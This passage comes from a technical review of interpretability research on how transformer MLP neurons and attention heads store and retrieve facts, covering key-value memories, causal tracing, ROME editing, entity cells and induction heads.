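| gᵢ·x | Activation if kᵢ·x = 2 | Activation if kᵢ·x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | −5.7 |
| −1 | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| −6 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

A neuron with a negative activation subtracts its value vector instead of adding it. If adding the vector makes "Paris" more likely, the neuron raises the probability of "Paris" in some contexts and lowers it just as strongly in others. A researcher who labels the neuron from its highest activations will see only the contexts where it raises the probability.

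The older activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for any negative input, while newer ones can output small negative numbers. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that these numbers affect performance, so they can't simply be treated as zero. When the researchers zeroed only the negative inputs to the activation function in one group of neurons, scores on grammar tests fell sharply, while other tasks suffered less. Ablating many more neurons of another kind, enough to harm general text prediction equally, largely spared grammar but did more damage on other benchmarks.

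Gerstner and Schütze also compared the directions that neurons read and write in 12 models. In the early and middle layers, many neurons write roughly the direction they read, which strengthens something already in the residual stream. In later layers, neurons more often write the opposite direction and so weaken what they read. "Memory" is an odd word for a neuron that strengthens its input. However, the classification counts two directions as similar if their cosine exceeds 0.5, so a neuron that turns "Ireland" into "Dublin", which does look like retrieval, could be classified with one that repeats "Ireland".

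A single key may also contain several patterns. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits neurons' weights into directions that each favour a small set of tokens. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions of 58% and 71% of these directions correctly picked out texts that activated the neuron more strongly, compared with 20% and 25% for a random baseline. The formula still applies to such a neuron, but its key no longer corresponds to a single pattern.

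### Arithmetic from partial rules

Arithmetic is a useful test of the key-value memory story because a model could either store the answer to every sum it has seen or follow a procedure something like the one children learn at school.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that language models do arithmetic using neither a general algorithm nor memorized answers. The researchers gave four models prompts such as "226 - 68 =" and used activation patching to rank neurons by their effect on the answer. In Llama3-8B, their main model, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers, or roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough to preserve most of the performance. The claim that few neurons matter therefore holds up well for this task, but about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

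Most of these neurons behaved like rules about numbers. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its value raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even, or when the result had a certain remainder. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule, requiring an overlap of at least 60% between the prompts that activated the neuron and the prompts the rule covers.

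Such rules can together single out one answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that one neuron boosts numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts numbers that end in 8, and a third boosts numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets all three boosts, so it gets the highest score even if each boost is small, although no neuron stores "226 − 68 = 158".

Ablations support this account. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and did less damage to other prompts. The loss was partial because other rules still boosted the right answer. Prompts the model answered wrongly had slightly more matching neurons than those it answered correctly, but those neurons gave the right answer a smaller total boost. The account also fits Sutter and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B adds almost as well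 after a supposed "carry" variable is deleted.

The key-value formula still holds here, and Nikankin and colleagues used it to find the rules. But the answer to the arithmetic problem, which a person would call the memory, exists only in the neurons' combined outputs. The categories also come from patterns that people noticed, so a neuron could fit a rule on 60% of its prompts and do something else on the rest.

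These findings all concerned sums written in digits. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same sums as digits, Python code and word problems. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked near the top in all three. With shared sets built from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer, Llama-3-8B kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers replaced the other late-layer neurons with averages. Removing the shared neurons damaged performance in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

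Naganna and colleagues then took arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model handles the formats with one circuit in different states.

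The result is more informative about values than about keys. These neurons push the model towards the answer, so copying their activations may simply copy the answer, even if the neurons reached those activations differently in the two formats. The labels were less stable than the neurons. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families of rules in all three formats (53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication). Partial agreement was much higher, with an average overlap between any two formats of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. A label such as "responds to even operands" may therefore be accurate for digits but incomplete for code, even when the neuron matters in both.

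### Neurons compared with learned features

Many researchers have given up on reading neurons directly and train sparse autoencoders instead. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, checked how much this helps. They treated each match score as a feature and put the neurons through a standard set of tests for autoencoders. In one of these, a language model summarises the texts on which a feature is active and then uses its summary to predict activity on new texts. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. The middle layers of two models scored as follows:

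| Model | Autoencoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons per token | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The neurons score close to the autoencoder, particularly if one keeps only the ten with the largest activations at each token. But the random network's score is also close, and the uncertainty on each score is larger than any of these gaps. The similarity between neurons and autoencoders therefore partly reflects how poorly the test separates good features from bad ones.

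In the same layers, the ten neurons with the largest activations accounted for only 16% of the variation in the Gemma layer's output and 24% in the Llama layer's. The rest came from the many neurons with smaller activations. An explanation that mentions only the strongest matches may be easy to read but omit most of what the layer adds to the residual stream.

Both methods looked worse in a human check. One of the researchers read the top ten texts for 50 features of each type from Gemma-2-2B, without knowing where each feature came from, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the 50 neurons and 35 of the 50 autoencoder features. This seems to contradict the 2020 study, in which every key had a pattern, but the two studies used different models and standards. The 2020 study required only three similar texts out of 25, while Ye and colleagues wanted a clear pattern across the feature's top texts.

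Autoencoders did better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, though Ye and colleagues call those scores highly unstable. They argue that a method for discovering features should have to outperform the model's own neurons, though they do not claim that neurons are the right units. On most of these tests, the autoencoders' advantage over neurons was small.

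### Memories built by formula

Another kind of evidence comes from writing down the weights of a fact-storing layer instead of training them. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for gated layers. Suppose each fact links a question vector qⱼ to an answer vector aⱼ. The simplest version of the construction has three steps.

1. Fill the two input matrices with random numbers. For any input x, multiply the two matches at each neuron to get a list of activations, φ(x).
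2. For each fact, multiply the answer vector by the activations that its question produces, aⱼφ(qⱼ)ᵀ, and add up the results to get the output matrix.
3. For a new input x, the layer then returns the sum over all facts of (φ(qⱼ)·φ(x)) aⱼ.

The factor φ(qⱼ)·φ(x) is approximately (qⱼ·x)². If x is one of the stored questions and the questions are nearly perpendicular, the factor is close to 1 for the right fact and close to 0 for the others. The small contributions of the other facts add up to interference, which limits how many facts fit. With F facts, m neurons and vectors of length d, the interference grows like √(F log F / md). To keep the interference below the signal, md must grow in proportion to F log F, and no design can improve on that rate.

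This layer is a key-value memory in two senses. Each neuron has a key and a value, as in any MLP layer, and each fact has a question as its key and an answer as its value. Individual neurons do not correspond to individual facts, because every fact uses all the neurons. Reading the neurons' random keys one at a time would not reveal any of the facts.

The paper's title refers to a further theorem that *any* MLP layer can be written as a sum over stored examples, after a correction for how the neurons' activations vary together. Like the sum over neurons, this is an identity. It holds for an untrained layer and for almost any sufficiently varied set of examples, so it does not show that training stored those examples.

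Garcia and colleagues found that storing facts was easier than using them in a one-layer transformer with synthetic facts. The MLP layer could return every answer correctly when given exact questions, but the whole model still made mistakes. Attention gives the MLP an imprecise version of the question, so the correct answer must outscore the others by enough to withstand the error. The whole model's accuracy caught up only once this margin was large enough.

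*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction with nearly the opposite layout. It reserves three neurons for each possible pair of subject and answer, or three million neurons for a thousand subjects and a thousand answers. This makes the facts easy to find but the layer enormous. The researchers assume this memory and study how attention learns to query it. When they replaced it with an MLP layer trained on the facts, attention learned a similar pattern. So we may not be able to tell much about a memory's layout from how the rest of the model queries it.

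A construction proves that some setting of the weights can do the job, and it gives an upper bound on the layer size needed. It does not prove that training finds that setting, and the two constructions here store facts in incompatible ways. Garcia and colleagues give an indirect argument about trained models, based on capacity. A gated neuron has three weight vectors of length d, so reserving one neuron per fact uses 3d parameters per fact. Earlier measurements suggest that trained language models store facts at close to the optimal rate, which this layout could not achieve. If those measurements are right, trained models must generally share neurons among facts, although a minority of facts could still have their own neurons.

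## Whether a fact is stored at one place in the MLP layers

Even if trained models use the same neurons for many facts, a single fact could still have a definite location, such as one layer or a small group of neurons. People often conflate three claims about location: that a researcher can read the fact at some place in the network, that altering this place alters the model's answer, and that the model stores the fact there and nowhere else.

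The final vector at "of" in the Louvre prompt shows why the first two claims do not establish the third. One can read "Paris" from that vector, and replacing it changes the answer. But the model computes the vector anew for every prompt, so the fact cannot be stored there between prompts. Showing that a fact is stored in one place requires evidence about the weights that also rules out copies elsewhere. The second claim may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct a fact, but deleting dangerous knowledge requires the third.

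### Knowledge neurons

The most specific proposal comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in a text, on queries such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. For a neuron whose normal activation is w̄, they computed the score

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

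where P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that neuron's activation. The formula turns the neuron up gradually from zero and adds together the resulting changes in probability. With everything else held fixed, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is the probability that "Dublin" would lose if the neuron were silent.

The researchers used the term "knowledge neurons" for neurons that scored highly on most of about nine phrasings of the same fact. They found 4.13 per fact on average, but they had adjusted the cutoff for each type of fact until the average fell between two and five, so the small number is partly a result of that choice. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts of different types shared almost none.

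Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The drop is weak evidence because the neurons were chosen using a score that already measures the effect of setting them to zero. Most of the probability also remained after the neurons were set to zero. In a better test, which used sentences from the web, the neurons were much more active on sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact (0.485) than on sentences that mentioned only the subject (0.019).

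Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' value vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. These neurons clearly influence the answer, but the edit failed about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that they don't hold the whole fact.

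### Tracing one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for layers instead of neurons. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It has three steps, shown here for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. Run the prompt normally and save every activation. The model answers "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer knows which landmark the prompt is about.
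3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for this example, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt was also effective, as expected, because the model computes its answer there.

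To test whether the MLP layers were necessary, the researchers held their outputs at the subject token in the noisy state. Restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers then no longer helped. Holding the attention outputs in the noisy state did not have a comparable effect.

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall properties of a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. This claim is narrower than "the MLP layers store facts" but broader than a claim about one layer. Tracing usually restores several neighbouring MLP layers at once, so it identifies a region rather than a single layer. They even conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

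### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

The researchers then tested the hypothesis by changing weights with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the output matrix W₂ of one MLP layer as a key-value memory. The key is the whole list of neuron activations that a fact's subject produces, not a single neuron's row of weights.

The first step is to find the key for the Space Needle. ROME runs 50 short random texts that each end in the name, and averages the layer's neuron activations at the last token. Call this average k*. The second step is to find a value v*, an output for the layer that makes the model continue with "Paris". An optimiser searches for this vector, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". The last step changes the weights so that the key retrieves the new value:

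W₂′ = W₂ + (v* − W₂k*) uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*

The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. Any other key k receives the fraction uᵀk / uᵀk* of the same change. If C is the identity matrix and all keys have length one, this fraction is the cosine between the two keys. A subject whose key has a cosine of 0.8 with the Space Needle's key then gets 80% of the change towards Paris, and a subject with a perpendicular key is unaffected. C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that many other texts use.

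Meng and colleagues tested their edits to GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false facts. After essentially every edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose old answer was still true, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on the similar subjects. Editing knowledge neurons hardly worked, as the new answer was more probable in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without an edit.

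The edits also affected the model's free-form text. After an edit that put Pierre Curie's work in medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. When the researchers varied the location of the edit, it worked best at the last token of the subject and in middle layers. Tracing had found the largest average effects there too, so two quite different methods seemed to point to the same location.

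### Tracing does not pick out the best layer to edit

Tracing and editing agree on average over many facts, but their results could still differ for individual facts. Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two methods fact by fact, on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If a fact's location determines where to edit it, editing layer 6 should work better for facts that tracing places at layer 6 than for other facts.

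A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain, and much of what the choice of layer explains is presumably the failure at the last one. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was clearest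 when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task that closely copies the tracing experiment.

In Hase and colleagues' reading, tracing is still informative because it shows where information about a fact travels during a run, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can override the answer. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because reordering a transformer's layers usually does serious damage, so it ought to matter where information enters the residual stream.

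If they are right, a successful edit supports the second of the three claims about location but not the third. Some later work uses ROME without causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL at an editing toolkit's default layer.

### How partial contributions add up to one answer

A transformer's output is a sum, so an edit can succeed at a layer that plays little part in the original answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied this sum in *Summing Up the Facts*, using prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. They measured how much each component directly raised the scores of many possible answers, including wrong ones.

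Some attention heads read from the subject and raised the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. They did this even when the prompt was about something else. With Michael Jordan as the subject, a head still promoted "basketball" when the prompt was about his country. Other heads read from the words "in the country of" and promoted countries in general, mostly independently of the subject. A third group did both. The MLP layers at the last token also promoted countries in general, without favoring the correct one.

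With invented scores, the sum works like this:

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| From "in the country of" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The subject's contribution gives Italy and Rome equal scores, and the relation's contribution gives three countries equal scores. Only their sum gives Italy the highest score, which softmax turns into a probability of 71% among these four answers. The arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B single out one number in much the same way.

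If an edit to one layer adds 5 to the score of France, its total becomes 7 and its probability rises to 94%. The edit has succeeded on every ordinary measure, yet each contribution that favoured Italy is still in the model. A real ROME edit replaces what its own layer returned for the subject but does not change the contributions of other layers. The optimiser only searches for a vector strong enough to outweigh them. Chughtai and colleagues cite earlier work which suggests that ROME may introduce such a "loud" fact. Makelov and colleagues' argument about patches that work by an unused route supports the same conclusion.

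Middle MLP layers may still play an important role. Chughtai and colleagues accept that earlier MLP layers supply much of the information that heads read from the subject. They measured direct effects on the output for a small handwritten set of facts, and did not study how the information reached the subject's position. Their results are evidence against a single step that looks up "Italy" and returns it, but they don't show whether one layer or many supplied the information about the Colosseum.

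### The last MLP layer of GPT-2

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, tested how much factual recall the final MLP layer of GPT-2 Small could do alone. For 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the contributions of about 3,040 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, starting with the strongest, and checked the right answer's rank in the vocabulary. The right answer reached the top ten for 18 prompts.

Most of the successes were phrases with few sensible endings, such as "300,000 km per", where "second" ranked first. None of the 15 prompts about capitals succeeded. For one about France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd in the layer's contribution, although the full model ranked it fifth. Balogh concludes that the layer mainly amplifies or suppresses candidates already in the residual stream.

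Balogh also applied the knowledge-neuron method to this layer, on 20 prompts. Eight neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, which would be unexpected if each neuron held a particular fact. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero *raised* the right answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", and that silencing them lets the factual answer through.

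By Dai and colleagues' definition, silencing any one neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability of the answer. The rise therefore probably comes from silencing 20 neurons at once, or from a ranking that includes neurons with large negative effects. Either way, the experiment isn't simply the BERT result with the opposite sign.

Balogh's suggestion that ROME edits routing instead of stored facts goes beyond the evidence, because Meng and colleagues placed factual recall in middle layers at the subject's last token, while Balogh studied the last layer at the end of the prompt. Balogh also accepts that middle layers may promote correct answers, and found no similar structure in any earlier layer of GPT-2 Small. The experiment does fit well with Chughtai and colleagues' finding that late MLP contributions favour a whole class of answers.

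### The same methods locate grammar

If the methods find places that specialise in facts, they should give different results for other kinds of knowledge. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied them to grammar. In BERT, the knowledge-neuron method traced the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" largely to two neurons. It identified one of them for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and the other for 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% with "that".

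Silencing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, so its effect was not limited to the words used to find it. But it made "scattered" less likely too. Grammar doesn't require a plural noun after "scattered", since English allows "scattered rioting" as well as "scattered houses", so the neuron seems to follow which words usually occur together. Silencing the neurons reversed only a small share of the model's choices, at most 5.2%.

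For grammar, causal tracing did not show the division between MLP layers in the middle and attention at the end. Niu and colleagues report that this division is also missing for many individual facts.

Locating grammar with the knowledge-neuron method weakens the inference from "this method found a few neurons" to "the model stores facts here", because the method finds neurons that influence a particular word, whatever the reason. It does not refute the claim that facts have a location, since a model has to encode both grammar and facts somewhere in its weights. Niu and colleagues go further and argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" that do not amount to knowledge. Part of that dispute is about what to call knowledge, but their claim also predicts that edits that change patterns of words should fail when the same fact is worded differently.

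### What an edit leaves unchanged

Niu and colleagues found that ROME changed the target statement at least 96% of the time across their test sets, but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. After a ROME edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". Given "Ottawa" as the start of a sentence, it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain".

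The failures on reversed statements are less damaging than they look. Models that learn "A is B" in ordinary training often fail to learn "B is A", and Chughtai and colleagues argue that one-way recall mechanisms would explain this. Meng and colleagues had also said that changing both directions takes two edits. An edited fact that works in only one direction may therefore resemble a naturally learned one. The synonym failure is more damaging, because the unedited model answered correctly for both "toothache" and "tooth pain", but the edit changed the answer for only one of them.

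Editing methods have even more trouble with the consequences of an edited fact. Niu and colleagues describe a test by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which an edit changes the university a man attended from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then name Boston, not Dublin, as the city where he studied. Editing methods succeeded about 90% of the time on rephrased versions of the edited fact but only about 50% of the time on implied facts like this one.

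Editing can also damage facts it should leave alone. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (*Representation Shattering in Transformers*, 2024) trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three separate rings. Each fact stated which entity was one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another. The model learned between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the ring, and could infer many it had never seen.

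The researchers then used ROME to give one entity a false neighbour. Accuracy on other facts fell by about 2 percentage points when the false neighbour was one place away from the true one, and by about 67 points when it was two places away. Even when the edit corrected a fact that the model had got wrong, accuracy fell by about 22 points on average. Accuracy also fell on the two rings that the edit did not concern.

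Nishi and colleagues traced the damage to the model's internal geometry. Before editing, the activations for the entities formed a ring that matched the data, and larger edits distorted the ring more. They found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct after inserting 36 false statements about the order of the months. They used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once across several layers. As the false answers moved further from the true ones, the ring of months broke up and scores on a general reasoning benchmark gradually declined.

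If each fact were stored in its own separate place, editing one should not disturb the others, so these losses are evidence that facts share structure. They are weaker evidence about how many places store any one fact. The artificial model was also very small and its facts were unusually interdependent, which may explain why a single edit did so much harm.

### A neuron for each entity

The best recent evidence for a precise location concerns the subject of a fact, not the whole fact. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for "entity cells", which are single MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or other entity. They gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. After standardising the activations against ordinary prompts, they ranked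 neurons by

S = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation)

which favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently whatever the prompt asks about the entity. For 99% of 200 popular entities, the top neuron lay in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

The researchers then multiplied a cell's activation by numbers as low as −3. When they multiplied the Obama cell's activation by −3, the score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a similar test. The test is harsher than ordinary ablation because a negative multiplier makes the cell write the opposite of its usual vector. This may erase information about Obama that other neurons supplied, so the test doesn't establish that the cell is the only source.

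In the reverse experiment, Yona and colleagues replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave X the average activations of many entities, and switched on the original entity's cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was among the top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's cell. They chose the best strength for each entity, so the 63.3% is somewhat inflated, but the gap is very large.

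An entity cell is more like an address than a stored fact. Switching on the Obama cell can help the model name his wife, but nothing suggests that the cell's own weights contain her name. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points to factual circuits spread over the rest of the model. This may also explain why a ROME edit can miss a synonym, since an edit tied to the key for one wording need not affect another wording that reaches the same information. By contrast, the top neuron for the FBI was the same for the acronym and the full name, and the top neuron for Paris was the same in several scripts.

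Whether the cells represent entities or names is less clear. In the researchers' list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, and so do Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads the activations at that word. The results across spellings and scripts show that the cells respond to more than one exact string, but some may still respond to part of a name.

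The other six models gave weaker support. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells passed the suppression test. This is useful evidence that further training need not move a cell, though the two models share most of their history. Qwen3-8B, a newer relative, had cells in early layers but noisier causal effects. Models from other families did much worse:

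| Model | Cells that passed suppression (of 200) | Of those, passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also harmed recall about the comparison entity, so even the model's relatively good activation score does not indicate a one-to-one match between cells and entities. These models may spread an entity over several neurons or identify it in some other way. The ranking starts with single neurons, so a low score is consistent with either possibility.

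## Attention heads as lookups

Any information about the Louvre that the MLP layers add at the word "Louvre" can affect the prediction after "of" only if attention heads carry it there. In the lookup story, this step is a search followed by a copy. As with the key-value formula for MLP layers, the architecture makes part of this description true of any head, even an untrained one, while the rest depends on the weights and the text.

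Let xⱼ be the stream at position j, and aᵢⱼ the weight that a head working at position i gives it after softmax. The head adds

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

to the stream at position i, and the weights depend on the matches (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ). Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the four matrices as two circuits: a query-key circuit, W_QᵀW_K, for where the head looks, and a value-output circuit, W_O W_V, for what it writes. Researchers can study each circuit partly without running the model. If they multiply W_O W_V by a token's embedding and then by the unembedding matrix, they get the change in every logit that would result from attending to that token alone.

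The attention formula guarantees only a weighted average. A head acts as a lookup only if nearly all the weight falls on one position, and it copies only if what its value-output circuit writes makes the model more likely to predict the token at that position.

### Sharp and blurred attention

Suppose a head attends to three positions. With an attention weight of 1, the first would raise the logit of "Paris" by 10, the second would do the same for "Rome", and the third for "Madrid".

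| Scores | Weights | Added to "Paris", "Rome", "Madrid" |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 2 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 9.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 5.8, 2.1, 2.1 |

The top row is nearly a lookup. In the bottom row the same position gets the most weight, but the other two together get 42%, so the head writes an average. A researcher who recorded only the most attended position would describe both cases identically.

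The weights depend only on the gaps between scores and the number of positions. If the best position scores 4 higher than each of two other positions, it gets 96% of the weight. With 999 other positions it gets about 5%, and it would need a gap of about 10.2 to get back to 96%. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention over the whole text cannot stay sharp when texts become long enough, because the gaps a trained model can produce are bounded. A claim that a head performs lookups should therefore specify how long the texts are.

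### Induction heads

The best example of a lookup is the induction head, which continues a pattern of the form "A B … A" with "B". If each word is one token and a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, the head continues the second "Mrs" with "Dursley".

1. In an early layer, a head at "Dursley" attends to the position just before it and adds information about "Mrs" to the stream at "Dursley".
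2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "Mrs". Its keys describe the token *before* each position, using what the earlier head wrote. The best match is therefore "Dursley", the position that follows the first "Mrs".
3. The value-output circuit copies "Dursley" and raises its logit.

These steps don't depend on what A and B are, so the head can complete pairs that never occurred in training. Ordinary one-layer models never develop the mechanism because it needs two heads in different layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head passes on the *position* of the first A and the induction head attends to the next position. The description "continues A B … A with B" can therefore be accurate for two heads that work differently inside.

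Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and it must raise that token's logit. This story is well specified, with a named set of inputs and a test for each circuit. They also proposed a much broader story, that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, and measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th token and the 500th.

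"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines 34 models at many points in training and measures how much better each predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error, at roughly the time when induction heads appeared. A third change could have caused both, so the paper also tests an altered architecture in which each key can include information from the previous token, which removes the need for a head in an earlier layer to supply it. One-layer models then improved in the same way, and deeper ones improved earlier in training.

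Ablations gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP layers, nearly all of the improvement came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing the heads also reduced the improvement, but Olsson and colleagues regarded this as only suggestive evidence that the heads cause most of it. They did not ablate their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and relied instead on correlations and the resemblance to small models.

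Induction can also make predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Models became worse at predicting this first "Mrs Potter" once they developed induction heads.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that met the definition also did more than repeat text literally. When one head processed a translated sentence, it attended to the words in the original that should come next in meaning, even where the word order differed. Another was tested on lines such as "purple frog: 2", in which the number encodes whether the line combines a colour or a month with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads match and copy abstract features as simpler heads match and copy tokens. If so, "repeats earlier text" describes these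 heads accurately on random tokens but is too narrow for ordinary prose.

Even heads that do repeat text can differ in how long a match they need. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Head 5.5 (layer 5, head 5) attended to the expected token after a match of one token, but head 5.1 did so reliably only after a match of two or more. When the researchers changed a word in real text with a longer match so that only one token still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

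### Function-vector heads and learning from examples

"In-context learning" more often means learning a task from examples in the prompt, such as a list of countries with their capitals. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested which heads support this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs contain a compact representation of the task.

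To identify function-vector heads, researchers averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced each head's output with its average. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer to the final question. Since the average output helps even when the examples are useless, it must carry something about the task rather than a word copied from an earlier position. Function-vector heads therefore fit the lookup description less well than induction heads do.

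The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But function-vector heads typically scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating the best induction heads could remove some function-vector heads too. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa.

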